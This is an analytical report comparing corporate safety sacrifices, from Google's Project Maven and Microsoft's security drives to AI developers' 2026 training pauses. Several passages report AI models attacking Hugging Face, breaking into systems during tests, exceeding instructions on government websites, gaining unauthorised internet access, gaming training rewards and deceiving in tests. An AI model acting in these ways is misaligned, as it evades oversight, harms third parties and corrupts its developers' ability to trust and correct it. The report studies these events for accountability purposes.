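Companies can punish one critic more easily than thousands. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to use AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned, because they feared the technology would help to kill people. That June Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles in which it promised not to design AI for weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

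The campaign is among the best evidence that staff can shift a company's priorities, because Google gave up business. It helped that the staff wanted one specific contract to end, that managers could end it without changing any major product, and that rivals were eager to hire Google's AI engineers. The contract was also small. Internal emails reportedly valued it at $15 million at first, perhaps rising to $250 million a year, which would have been about 0.2 per cent of Alphabet's 2017 revenue.

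Google kept its pledge on weapons for more than six years but dropped it under strong commercial pressure. It removed the pledge in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition. By then several rivals were openly seeking military work. Staff had also lost some bargaining power, since Google had cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023 and fired around 50 people in 2024 after protests over a contract with the Israeli government.

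In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety could catch up. They called this "pacing", a term that came from Wang, whom OpenAI fired that autumn. Companies slowed some work afterwards, but the attack and the investigations that followed would have pushed them to do so anyway. The request also covered a company's whole business, so it was much more expensive to grant than a request to cancel one contract.

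Staff have most leverage when a company can't replace them quickly and believes they will leave. A few dozen people who know how to run a large training job may therefore matter more than a thousand signatures on a petition. OpenAI's staff had this leverage in 2023 but used it to bring back Altman after his dismissal, partly out of loyalty and partly to protect their planned share sale. Victor and Efrati's *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens* reports that even Aleksander Madry, the head of a team that evaluated AI risks, was among three senior researchers who resigned on the night of the dismissal.

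Equity can also keep a worried employee quiet. Someone with $2 million in unvested shares normally loses all of them by resigning. A company that wanted to hear bad news could let safety staff who resign over a documented concern keep earning shares for another year. This would cost the company little if such resignations were rare, and if they became common, the board would have good reason to investigate.

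## Microsoft's security drives of 2002 and 2023 to 2026

Microsoft has experienced most of the pressures and reforms described so far, including staff warnings, an outside inquiry, new bonuses and new reporting lines. It has twice tried to give security a higher priority, in 2002 and from 2023. Computer security leaves better records than most kinds of safety, so it is possible to see what each attempt cost, what it achieved and how the effects of the first one faded.

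### The worms and the memo

In 2001 the worms Code Red and Nimda (programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next) attacked Microsoft's web server software, Internet Information Services (IIS). The analyst firm Gartner told businesses hit by both to start looking at rival products immediately. Its analyst John Pescatore complained that patches for IIS arrived "almost weekly" (Redmond Channel Partner, *Gartner*, 2001). Late that year an embarrassing flaw turned up in Windows itself. *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (Thurrott, 2002) traces Microsoft's whole security drive to senior executive Jim Allchin's reaction to that flaw.

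Some of Microsoft's engineers had started earlier. Michael Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that he belonged to a small team that helped product groups one at a time and could not keep up. In autumn 2001 the group building .NET, a new platform for writing and running programs, found such serious flaws that it paused development, trained everyone and looked for more. That December Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, and gave him a book on secure code that Howard had co-written, which Gates had read by the following Monday.

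On 15 January 2002 Gates emailed all staff that when they faced a choice between new features and security, "we need to choose security". His example was a change to the email program Outlook. The Register, which printed the memo, replied that it had taken years of public humiliation to get that simple change. *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), a guide to judging the company published on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, warned that progress would be hard to measure.

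### Two months without new features

Microsoft then stopped work on Windows. Gates told customers that July that more than 8,500 engineers had put their work aside, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*. He said he had expected this to take 30 days, but it had taken nearly twice as long and cost over $100 million. Microsoft (2003) later gave figures of more than 11,000 engineers and ten weeks. Thurrott puts the halt at 10 to 12 weeks and says it also held up updates to two existing versions of Windows. Microsoft's revenue that year was about $28 billion, so the direct cost was less than half of 1 per cent of revenue. The halt also delayed Windows Server 2003, the company's next server system.

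The engineers learned threat modelling, which means listing what an attacker might want, each way of getting at it and what would stop them. They found half of the bugs through this exercise. They also removed the networking function behind the 2001 flaw from the server system, and switched off or restricted more than 20 services that might previously have run by default, including IIS. A product team would normally resist such changes, because customers then have to turn on things that used to work automatically.

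The halt came late for Windows Server 2003, which was already in testing. Redmond Channel Partner's *Managing Expectations on Trustworthy Computing* (2003) pointed out that the review started two years into development, so engineers were checking code they had written before security became a priority.

### A routine for every product

Microsoft could not halt Windows development every year, so it turned the exercise into a standard process called the Security Development Lifecycle. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the steps. While a product team is planning, the central security team assigns it a "security buddy", an adviser who tells it what it must achieve before release. Designers write threat models and record every part of the program that an attacker could reach. Programmers scan their code with automatic tools and feed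 the program malformed data to see whether it breaks. During testing, the team reviews its code again, including code from earlier versions.

The central team carries out a Final Security Review two to six months before the product is finished. It rechecks bugs that the product team dismissed as harmless and, for major products, tries to break in. If it finds a pattern of flaws, the product team is supposed to go back and fix both the flaws and whatever let them through.

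However, Lipner and Howard write that the review shows the product team and senior management how well the software is likely to withstand attack, rather than simply passing or failing it. A team could not skip the review, but executives apparently still decided what to do about a bad result, much as Sam Altman does with the advice of OpenAI's safety panel. The process therefore depended on executives continuing to care about the results.

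The early results were impressive. Microsoft compared the number of security bulletins, the notices it issues about flaws, for products with and without the new methods:

| Products compared | Period | Without the new methods | With them |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 (serious flaws only) | First 320 days on sale | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000, before and after a reviewed update | 15 months each | 13 | 3 |
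| Exchange 2000, before and after a reviewed update | 21 months each | 7 | 1 |

A fall from 40 to 9 is too large to be luck, but the number of bulletins doesn't measure harm. Microsoft decides which flaws deserve a bulletin and how serious they are, and it rated the Windows 2000 flaws in hindsight because it had no formal scale when that system came out. The count also depends on how hard outsiders look for flaws. The SQL Server and Exchange figures compare each product with itself at an earlier date, so the later counts may be lower because researchers had already found the easy flaws. But more people were probably searching Windows for flaws in 2003 than in 2000, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was.

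IIS is the most convincing case. Gartner had told customers to consider abandoning it, but its new version needed only one security bulletin in its first two years, for a component that was off by default. Microsoft later said that Windows Vista was on course for about half as many vulnerabilities as an updated Windows XP, despite containing more code. But a single flaw can still do enormous damage. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread around the world through a hole in Windows that the new server system also had.

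### How the drive wore off

By 2014 Microsoft's future depended on Azure, its cloud computing service, which was far behind Amazon's. That September Microsoft laid off about 2,100 people, including an undisclosed number from the Trustworthy Computing group that had led the 2002 security drive. It split the rest of the group between the cloud division and the legal department, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Trustworthy Computing Group Gets Axe in Microsoft Layoffs* (2014).

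Scott Charney, who led the group, wrote in Microsoft's *Looking Forward* (2014) that he had designed the change himself and that it did not reflect a loss of commitment. He argued that methods built for boxed software with a three-year cycle were too slow for the cloud. He said his team would keep its company-wide responsibility for the Security Development Lifecycle and work more closely with engineers. OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2026 for moving its safety teams into research.

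Charney was probably right about the pace. But his team now belonged to the division under the most pressure to ship features, and there was no longer a strong central group outside it. The Microsoft Security Response Center decides which reported flaws the company will fix. Former employees told ProPublica that its staff had once considered themselves the "conscience of the company", and that product teams listened to them for a while after Gates's memo, but that their influence then faded. The former employees said the centre was short of people, received hundreds or thousands of reports a month, and learned to look for reasons not to fix things. Nate Warfield, who joined the centre in 2016, said that people in Azure won promotion for releasing something new, not for fixing security bugs.

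Andrew Harris, a security specialist at Microsoft, found a flaw in a product that let people reach nearly all their programs with a single login. A hacker who had broken into a customer's server could use the flaw to forge credentials and enter the customer's cloud accounts almost without trace. The response centre declined to act because the hacker would have to get into the server first. Harris then suggested telling customers to turn off the single login until Microsoft had a permanent fix. By his account, a product manager replied that this could alienate the federal government, lose Microsoft a Pentagon contract worth billions and give up an advantage over a competitor.

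Harris left in August 2020. Within months, it emerged that the Russian hackers behind the SolarWinds attack had used the flaw to steal data from US agencies. Harris now works for a Microsoft competitor, but three former colleagues remembered his complaints, and Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. The company said it had reviewed the flaw several times and that its assessment matched the industry consensus.

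### What the review board found

In May and June 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how they did it.

When someone logs in, Microsoft's systems issue a digital pass and sign it with a secret key. Anyone with the key can sign passes too. The hackers had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had meant to retire in March 2021. It should have worked only for personal accounts, but another flaw let it open business and government mailboxes. Microsoft replaced these keys by hand until 2021, when the procedure contributed to a major cloud outage and the company stopped replacing them at all. It had not yet automated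 the job, and it had no alert for aging keys.

An outage costs money immediately and every customer notices, while an old key costs nothing until someone steals it.

The board had other evidence against Microsoft. It was the State Department, not Microsoft, that noticed the break-in, using an alert it had built from activity logs for which Microsoft charged extra. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the hackers had obtained the key, but soon realised that it had no evidence for an important part of it. It admitted this to the board in November but did not correct the public version until the following March, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. By the end of the review Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key. The same hackers had entered its network in 2021 through the laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought.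 In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a different group, linked to Russian intelligence, had broken into sensitive corporate email accounts.

The board's comparison with other cloud providers is more telling than the mistakes it found, because an inquiry into any breach will find mistakes. The board listed eight protections that would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the attack, each already used by at least one major provider. Google, for instance, had rebuilt its login systems after hackers attacked it in 2009. The board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul, and that the company had drifted from the principles in Gates's memo. It advised Microsoft to publish a plan with deadlines and to consider giving new features lower priority until security had improved substantially.

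### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft had announced a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, while the board was still investigating. After the board reported, Nadella committed the whole company to the programme and told staff to choose security over new features, as Gates had done 22 years earlier. The programme promised security by design, by default and in operations, which was nearly the same slogan as the earlier drive's "secure by design, by default and in deployment".

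The programme brought in the security bonuses and deputy security chiefs described earlier, along with a central register of risks. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, or 374,000 months of work. The figures for the halt of 2002 imply between 17,000 and 27,500 months, so the new programme was roughly 14 to 22 times as large, at a company with four to five times as many employees. A press release from February 2026, Lift's *Microsoft reforça segurança digital com novas capacidades para proteger clientes* (2026), raised the number of engineers to 35,000. These are Microsoft's own estimates, and they may include work that its engineers would have done anyway.

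*Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, a sceptical commentary, accepts that the company seemed sincere but rejects its claim that the SFI was the largest such effort in history, because Microsoft did not halt development of its main products as it had in 2002. A halt would be harder for cloud services that engineers change every day, but Microsoft could have paused new features while repairs continued, as the board suggested.

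By July 2026, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), phishing-resistant login methods protected 99.97 per cent of the combinations of user and device at the company. Microsoft had also cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources, removed 1.4 million unused apps and fixed more than 550,000 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. More than 99 per cent of full-time employees had completed compulsory training. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) reports that three of the programme's objectives had reached their target, three were close to it and twelve had made significant progress.

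### Locked doors and break-ins

Training rates and engineer numbers only measure effort. The figures on logins and unused apps are better, because they show how many routes into its systems Microsoft has closed. None of these measures shows how often hackers got in, how long they stayed or how many customers they harmed.

High coverage can also be misleading when an attacker needs only one gap, such as the single laptop that was enough in 2021. If Microsoft had a million combinations of user and device, 99.97 per cent coverage would leave 300 unprotected. Microsoft reports that it now prevents 83 per cent of its software-building systems from using unapproved sources of code, which suggests that about one in six still can.

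The 2023 attack suggests more useful measures. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and a customer discovered the breach. Microsoft could publish how long intruders typically go unnoticed and what share of break-ins it discovers on its own. It could also hire outsiders to attack its systems without warning and report how often they succeed.

Serious breaches have continued. In July 2025 hackers, some of whom Microsoft linked to China, broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. Microsoft had released fixes earlier that month, but they were incomplete. The victims ran the software on their own servers, so figures about the security of Microsoft's own systems would not have revealed the problem. One episode does not prove that the programme failed, because there might have been more breaches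 without it.

Independent judgements are scarce. Microsoft's leaders say they are seeing results (Geller, 2026, *Accountability, oversight and AI*), but they are hardly neutral. The Cyber Safety Review Board could have repeated its comparison of Microsoft with other providers, but the government dismissed its members. James Forshaw, an outside researcher whom Microsoft has rewarded for his work, wrote in 2022 that exploitable bugs were definitely harder to find than 20 years earlier, but that there were more places to look. His account gives some support to the view that the first drive had lasting value, and it also shows why fewer flaws in each program may not reduce harm overall.

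In February 2026 Microsoft replaced its head of security, Charlie Bell, with Hayete Gallot, who came from Google's cloud business. In *Updates in two of our core priorities*, Nadella (2026) wrote that he and Bell had planned the change for some time because Bell wanted to return to engineering. According to CRN's *Microsoft Hires Ex-Google Cloud President Hayete Gallot As New Security Chief*, Gallot had previously led sales efforts at Microsoft, and a spokesperson looked forward to the "next phase of growth in Microsoft Security". In *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future*, Uren (2026) feared that the company now cared more about selling security products than about making its products secure.

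Microsoft's charges for the logs that exposed the 2023 attack show that it has a conflict of interest. But Gallot reports directly to Nadella, and the programme was still setting and reporting on targets five months after her appointment. Her background is a reason to watch what Microsoft does, but it is not yet evidence of a retreat.

### How the two drives compare

The 2002 halt is one of the clearest cases of a large technology company delaying important products for safety. Microsoft gave its reasons at the time, accepted a delay twice as long as planned, and covered the cost.

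The best equivalent from the current drive is Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves images of a user's screen so that the user can search them later. Microsoft announced it in May 2024, less than three weeks after Nadella's memo. Security researchers soon showed that hackers could easily read the stored data. Microsoft withdrew Recall from the launch of its new AI computers that June and did not release it widely until April 2025, with stronger protection. This was a long delay for a prominent product, but outsiders found the problem, so Microsoft's usual internal checks had either missed it or failed to stop the announcement.

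Both drives moved many staff to security. It is easier to see what Microsoft gave up in 2002, because the engineers stopped building Windows. There is no public list of the features that the current drive's 34,000 engineers would otherwise have built. Microsoft has also given up some income by ending its charge for some security logs, which the board had criticised.

There is no public example from either drive of security staff blocking something the chief executive wanted. Gates ordered the halt himself. The Final Security Review substantially changed the default settings of Windows Server 2003, which is evidence of influence, but executives were on the reviewers' side at the time. The new deputy security chiefs have not faced a publicly known test of this kind.

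Microsoft's changes after 2002 lasted for years and improved several generations of products. They did not last through its competition with Amazon in cloud computing, even though the company kept the written process and Charney kept his title. The Secure Future Initiative is three years old, and customers, Congress and the press have watched it closely for most of that time. It will be properly tested only after a few years without an embarrassing breach, when a rival is ahead and the precautions look expensive.

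### How voluntary the drives were

No law required Microsoft to stop work on Windows in 2002, but customers were threatening to leave. Gates wrote in his memo that people would not use the company's new services if they did not trust them. This commercial motive meant that improving security also served sales, at least while customers were angry.

The current drive was also voluntary in the sense used here, because the review board could only make recommendations. But the board was investigating when Microsoft launched the programme, and the US government was both a victim and a major customer. Microsoft probably would not have done as much without the investigation, since it corrected one web page only after repeated questions.

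If Harris is right, the hope of winning a government contract helped persuade Microsoft managers to keep quiet about a flaw. But after the 2023 attack, the risk of losing government business gave Microsoft a reason to spend heavily on security. A large customer therefore encourages safety only if it can find out about problems. The State Department could do so in 2023 only because it had paid for better logs.

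### What AI companies can and cannot copy

Threat modelling, early reviews and features that stay off by default would all suit AI products. A two-month halt would too, although it was easier for Microsoft in 2002 because few customers had a practical alternative to Windows.

AI companies would find Microsoft's way of measuring results much harder to copy. Microsoft learned within a year that its new server system had fewer serious flaws. But if a company's AI models caused a disaster once every five years on average, and new precautions cut the rate to once every ten, the chance of getting through five years without a disaster would rise only from about 37 to 61 per cent. Neither five quiet years nor a disaster in the second year would therefore be good evidence of whether the precautions had worked. Managers who wanted to drop the precautions could point to the quiet years, and nobody could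 answer them with figures like Microsoft's counts of security bulletins.

Security engineers also know how to fix most of what they find. Microsoft could replace an old key, and Google had already shown how to automate this. But if a model deceives its users, there may be no single fault to repair, and its developer may have to retrain it without being sure of the result. Many of the people at risk from AI will not be the developer's customers, so they cannot threaten to switch to another supplier as the users of IIS did.

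The review board's method would work better for AI than counting security bulletins, because it can judge a company without a long series of disasters. The board obtained private information about one failure, asked competitors how they handled the same danger, and found that Microsoft lacked protections that others had. A similar inquiry could ask every AI developer how it monitors models during tests and publish the differences. OpenAI was not doing this monitoring adequately before the attack on Hugging Face.

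## What AI companies have given up for safety

It is easier to establish what AI companies gave up for their safety precautions than whether the precautions work, since the companies have nothing like Microsoft's counts of security bulletins. Nearly all the well-documented cases of companies giving something up come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and most date from 2026.

| What the company did | Trigger | How long | Cost | Who decided | Commercial reason for the same choice |
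|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic kept its first Claude model private, 2022 | Fear of speeding up a race | Until March 2023 | Perhaps an early lead in chatbots | Its leaders | None obvious |
| Anthropic refused two military uses, February 2026 | Pentagon demand | Still refusing when a court ruled in March | Contract worth up to $200 million, and other customers | Dario Amodei | Public goodwill |
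| Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The model's hacking ability | No general release planned | Wider sales of its best model | Not public | High running costs |
| Anthropic froze its training tasks and moved staff to security, April 2026 | Faulty tasks, growing exposure to attack | About a month for the freeze, longer for staff | Most new product features | Security team led the staff moves | Protecting its own secrets |
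| OpenAI paused training, summer 2026 | Hugging Face attack | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Later models delayed | Not public | Reputation before a share listing |
| OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Possible Critical hacking ability | Several weeks | Later launch | Not public | Avoiding blame for misuse |
| Anthropic paused riskier training, August 2026 | Break-ins by its models during tests | Several weeks | Not disclosed | Not public | Reputation before a share listing |
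| OpenAI paused training again, September 2026 | More unauthorised actions by its models | About six days | Not disclosed | Not public | Political pressure |
| OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and overreach in tests | No new date given | A launch planned for October | Not public | Customers want agents that obey |

### OpenAI's two pauses and a missing model

After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the pause on 18 August and cited "great cost and delays" without giving a figure. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused any development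 over safety.

By a rough calculation, OpenAI's two-week halt in training may have wasted about $300 million. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) cites reports that the company had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter, which implies costs of $19 billion, or almost $1.5 billion a week. The estimate assumes that a tenth of that paid for the training that stopped. The real figure could be much lower, because OpenAI may have used the chips for other work.

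The timing was awkward because investors were already disappointed that OpenAI was growing more slowly than Anthropic. But Sam Altman said the next model would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later releases. OpenAI also restarted its largest training run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that it was on hold. Yicai reports that some people online suspected the pause was marketing and wondered whether AI companies would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly. That suspicion seems unfair to the first pause, since the Hugging Face attack was real, but it is reasonable for any later pause with no publicly known incident behind it.

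The second pause came on 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). In one case, the agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI later gave another trigger, an internal research model that had used a misconfiguration to get limited internet access that month.

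OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after a six-day pause, having barred its frontier models from accessing the internet during training. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system, so the pause had not been long enough to find every weakness. No law had required OpenAI to pause, and President Trump had just told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

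The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence than either pause, because OpenAI gave up a specific product with a planned launch month and stated its safety reason at the time. The model was supposed to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). The loss was limited, though. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra that same month and two related models the week before, so it had plenty of new products to sell. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions would also have been risky to sell to businesses.

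News outlets disagree about how final the decision was. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls it a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company chose not to release the model. OpenAI announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet Trump in Washington, when it was useful for the company to appear careful.

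### What Anthropic stopped before anyone was watching

Anthropic trains its models on large numbers of practice tasks, and by spring 2026 it was producing them faster than it could check them. Some rewarded cheating or were impossible to solve honestly. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze all changes to the tasks for about a month in April while staff rebuilt the system, and it found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks. Two months earlier, it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards.

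Also in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before going back to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

This happened about three months before the Hugging Face attack, so no public disaster forced it. That makes it some of the best evidence of a shift in priorities at an AI company. But Anthropic described it in detail only on 31 August, after its own models had broken into real computer systems. By then it had a strong reason to show that it had been careful. Better security also protects the company's secrets, and the freeze covered only changes to the training tasks, which is less drastic than stopping training.

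In this work, Anthropic had concentrated on training and on its own staff's use of agents, and had given too little attention to tests, especially those run by outside partners. The break-ins it reported on 30 July happened in those tests. Anthropic then paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks.

Axios reported on 19 August, in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), that Anthropic saw no need for a pause on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observes that OpenAI and Anthropic now seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety while both prepared to sell shares to the public.

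### Selling a dangerous model to a few customers

Anthropic has also limited who can use its models. In April 2026 it withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities, according to its technical description of the model. Instead, a limited set of partners would use it to find and fix security flaws before attackers could exploit them. The 244-page description was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling generally, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

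Anthropic still had customers for the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced that approved organisations could get it through Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations to the programme and sold Claude Fable 5, a model with stronger safeguards, to everyone else. A draft announcement that leaked in March reportedly described Mythos as very expensive to run, so a wide release might have been impractical at first anyway.

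Anthropic's successor model, Mythos 5, became unavailable for a time in 2026, but this does not count as restraint because it happened as a result of US export controls. Some American organisations got the model back only after the government approved, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records.

Anthropic may have given up more in 2022, when it had a working version of Claude months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It kept the model for research, partly to avoid speeding up an AI race, and didn't release it until March 2023. Anthropic lost the chance to release first, though nobody can know whether Claude would have become as popular as ChatGPT.

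### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February, arguing among other things that current AI was not reliable enough to control autonomous weapons. That was a safety argument as this report uses the term, while the objection to surveillance was mainly about civil liberties.

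The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he would label the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue that year.

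On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction that paused the label, Particle News reported. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which would violate the First Amendment. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law while it considered the case.

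Anthropic did benefit when its Claude app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart that weekend. But Amodei could not have counted on that when he refused, and the possible losses were much larger than the original contract. This is the clearest case of an AI company keeping a limit despite threats from a powerful customer. However, the dispute was about how a customer could use a model, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would delay one of its own launches.

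The large, established companies offer fewer examples, and neither Amazon nor Meta gave up much revenue in the two cases here. Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to American police in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, and extended the ban indefinitely the next year. Meta announced Voicebox, a speech generator, in 2023 but withheld it because people could misuse it.

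### Promises that would have cost less

Companies have also skipped or delayed safety measures that would have required little sacrifice. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety report it had promised to publish for its major models, then published a short one about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental, though the public could already use it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its report about six weeks later.

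A late report prevents outsiders from checking a company's tests before people start using the model, though the company may still have run them. Writing a report takes far less time than strengthening a model's safeguards, so a company that will not delay a release for the report seems unlikely to delay one for work that takes longer.

Safety testing has sometimes been rushed. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's newest models had only a few days, compared with several months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities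 only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation may speed up tests that staff can specify in advance, but people can still need time to find new kinds of failure.

In July 2023 OpenAI made its most ambitious promise, which was to give its new Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received close to that share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, less than a year after the pledge.

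A company could have kept this promise without continuing to give safety a fifth of its computing power. If it had 100 units when it made the pledge and doubled its supply every year, the 20 units it promised would be only 2.5 per cent of the 800 units it had three years later. The pledge also did not make clear how much the team should get in any year, so managers could refuse a request without obviously breaking the pledge.

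### How much goes to safety

No large AI developer regularly publishes the share of its staff, spending and computing power that goes to safety, and the figures that exist are hard to compare. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in January 2024 that Meta had about 40,000 people working on safety and security and had spent more than $20 billion on them since 2016. That was roughly 3 per cent of Meta's revenue of about $650 billion from 2016 to 2023. But the 40,000 included thousands of people who review posts, and the spending total does not show how much Meta spends on testing its AI models.

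At the other extreme, The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI's safety team had only two or three members for most of the previous year. Other xAI staff may have done some safety work, which is one reason safety staff are hard to count. Some work also has more than one purpose. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, and Anthropic's 150 engineers worked on security and on reliability, which customers pay for.

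OpenAI has published an unusually specific estimate that monitoring its models adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored work. It has not disclosed how much of its total computing power that work uses, so outsiders cannot calculate the overall increase. If the work used a tenth of the total, monitoring would add 2 per cent to the total.

Companies have some reason to keep a detailed breakdown of their computing power secret, because it would help rivals guess what they are building. An embedded assessor could check the records and publish only the percentage that goes to safety. The company would have to define safety work first and keep the same definition from year to year. Otherwise, it could raise the figure by relabelling people as safety staff.

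### What the safety scores measure

Outside researchers have therefore mostly scored what companies put in writing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published their reasons for all 780 scores.

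Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice from each of the others would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could close much of the gap without new research. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal audit, and only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored well for having a board risk committee. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Some commitments had become weaker in later versions without a clear explanation.

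These scores measure commitments, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may not do what its framework promises. OpenAI got credit for its board committee, but its models attacked Hugging Face seven months after the study. A company may also do more than it promises. Anthropic's work in April 2026 came too late for the study and would have been hard to predict even from a close reading of its framework.

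In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts gives each company a letter grade based on public evidence and a questionnaire that companies can choose to answer. The July 2025 edition used 33 indicators in six areas, including current harms, safety frameworks and how companies share information. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. In December 2025, OpenAI rose to a C+ and Google DeepMind to a C, while Anthropic kept its C+. No company got better than a D in either edition for its plans to control AI that surpasses people.

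Some of the index's indicators measure conduct, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release. But a company can also raise its grade by answering the questionnaire or publishing a policy it already had, neither of which makes a product safer. The institute campaigns for much tighter limits on AI, so its overall grades reflect a demanding standard. The individual indicators are more useful than the overall grades because a reader who disagrees with that standard can still check them.

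### Why the companies held back

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI executives told two worried employees that tests had to move quickly. Within weeks of the attack, the company had stopped training. Its chief executive, its written framework and its board committee's power to intervene had not changed. Its safety teams had moved into the research division in July, but it is hard to see why that would have made a pause more likely. The attack is a much better explanation, and the same kind of explanation fits Anthropic's pause in August, which followed similar break-ins by its own models.

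Internal rules probably mattered more with GPT-6 Astra. That model had played no part in the attack, and the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow the model's development, as Axios reported at the time. But the attack had happened only weeks earlier, so ignoring the rule would have been unusually embarrassing for OpenAI.

Anthropic's staff moves in April are the most promising evidence that a safety team can influence what its company does. Anthropic says its security team directed the effort and could override other work, including research, where necessary. That sounds like real authority to stop work, but Anthropic has not said where the authority came from or whether Amodei wanted the change anyway.

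There is less evidence for the other mechanisms. No public evidence links any of these cases to anyone's bonus. Outsiders cannot tell whether the two delays that OpenAI's board committee requested correspond to any of these cases, and Apollo's advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 may not have been decisive.

Leaders' convictions explain the two decisions that exposed Anthropic to the largest commercial losses, keeping Claude private in 2022 and refusing the Pentagon. Convictions can change, however, and Anthropic weakened its written commitment to pause in the same month it refused the Pentagon. Government pressure explains little of the restraint, partly because it pushed companies both toward restraint and away from it. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but the Pentagon had tried to make Anthropic drop its limits.

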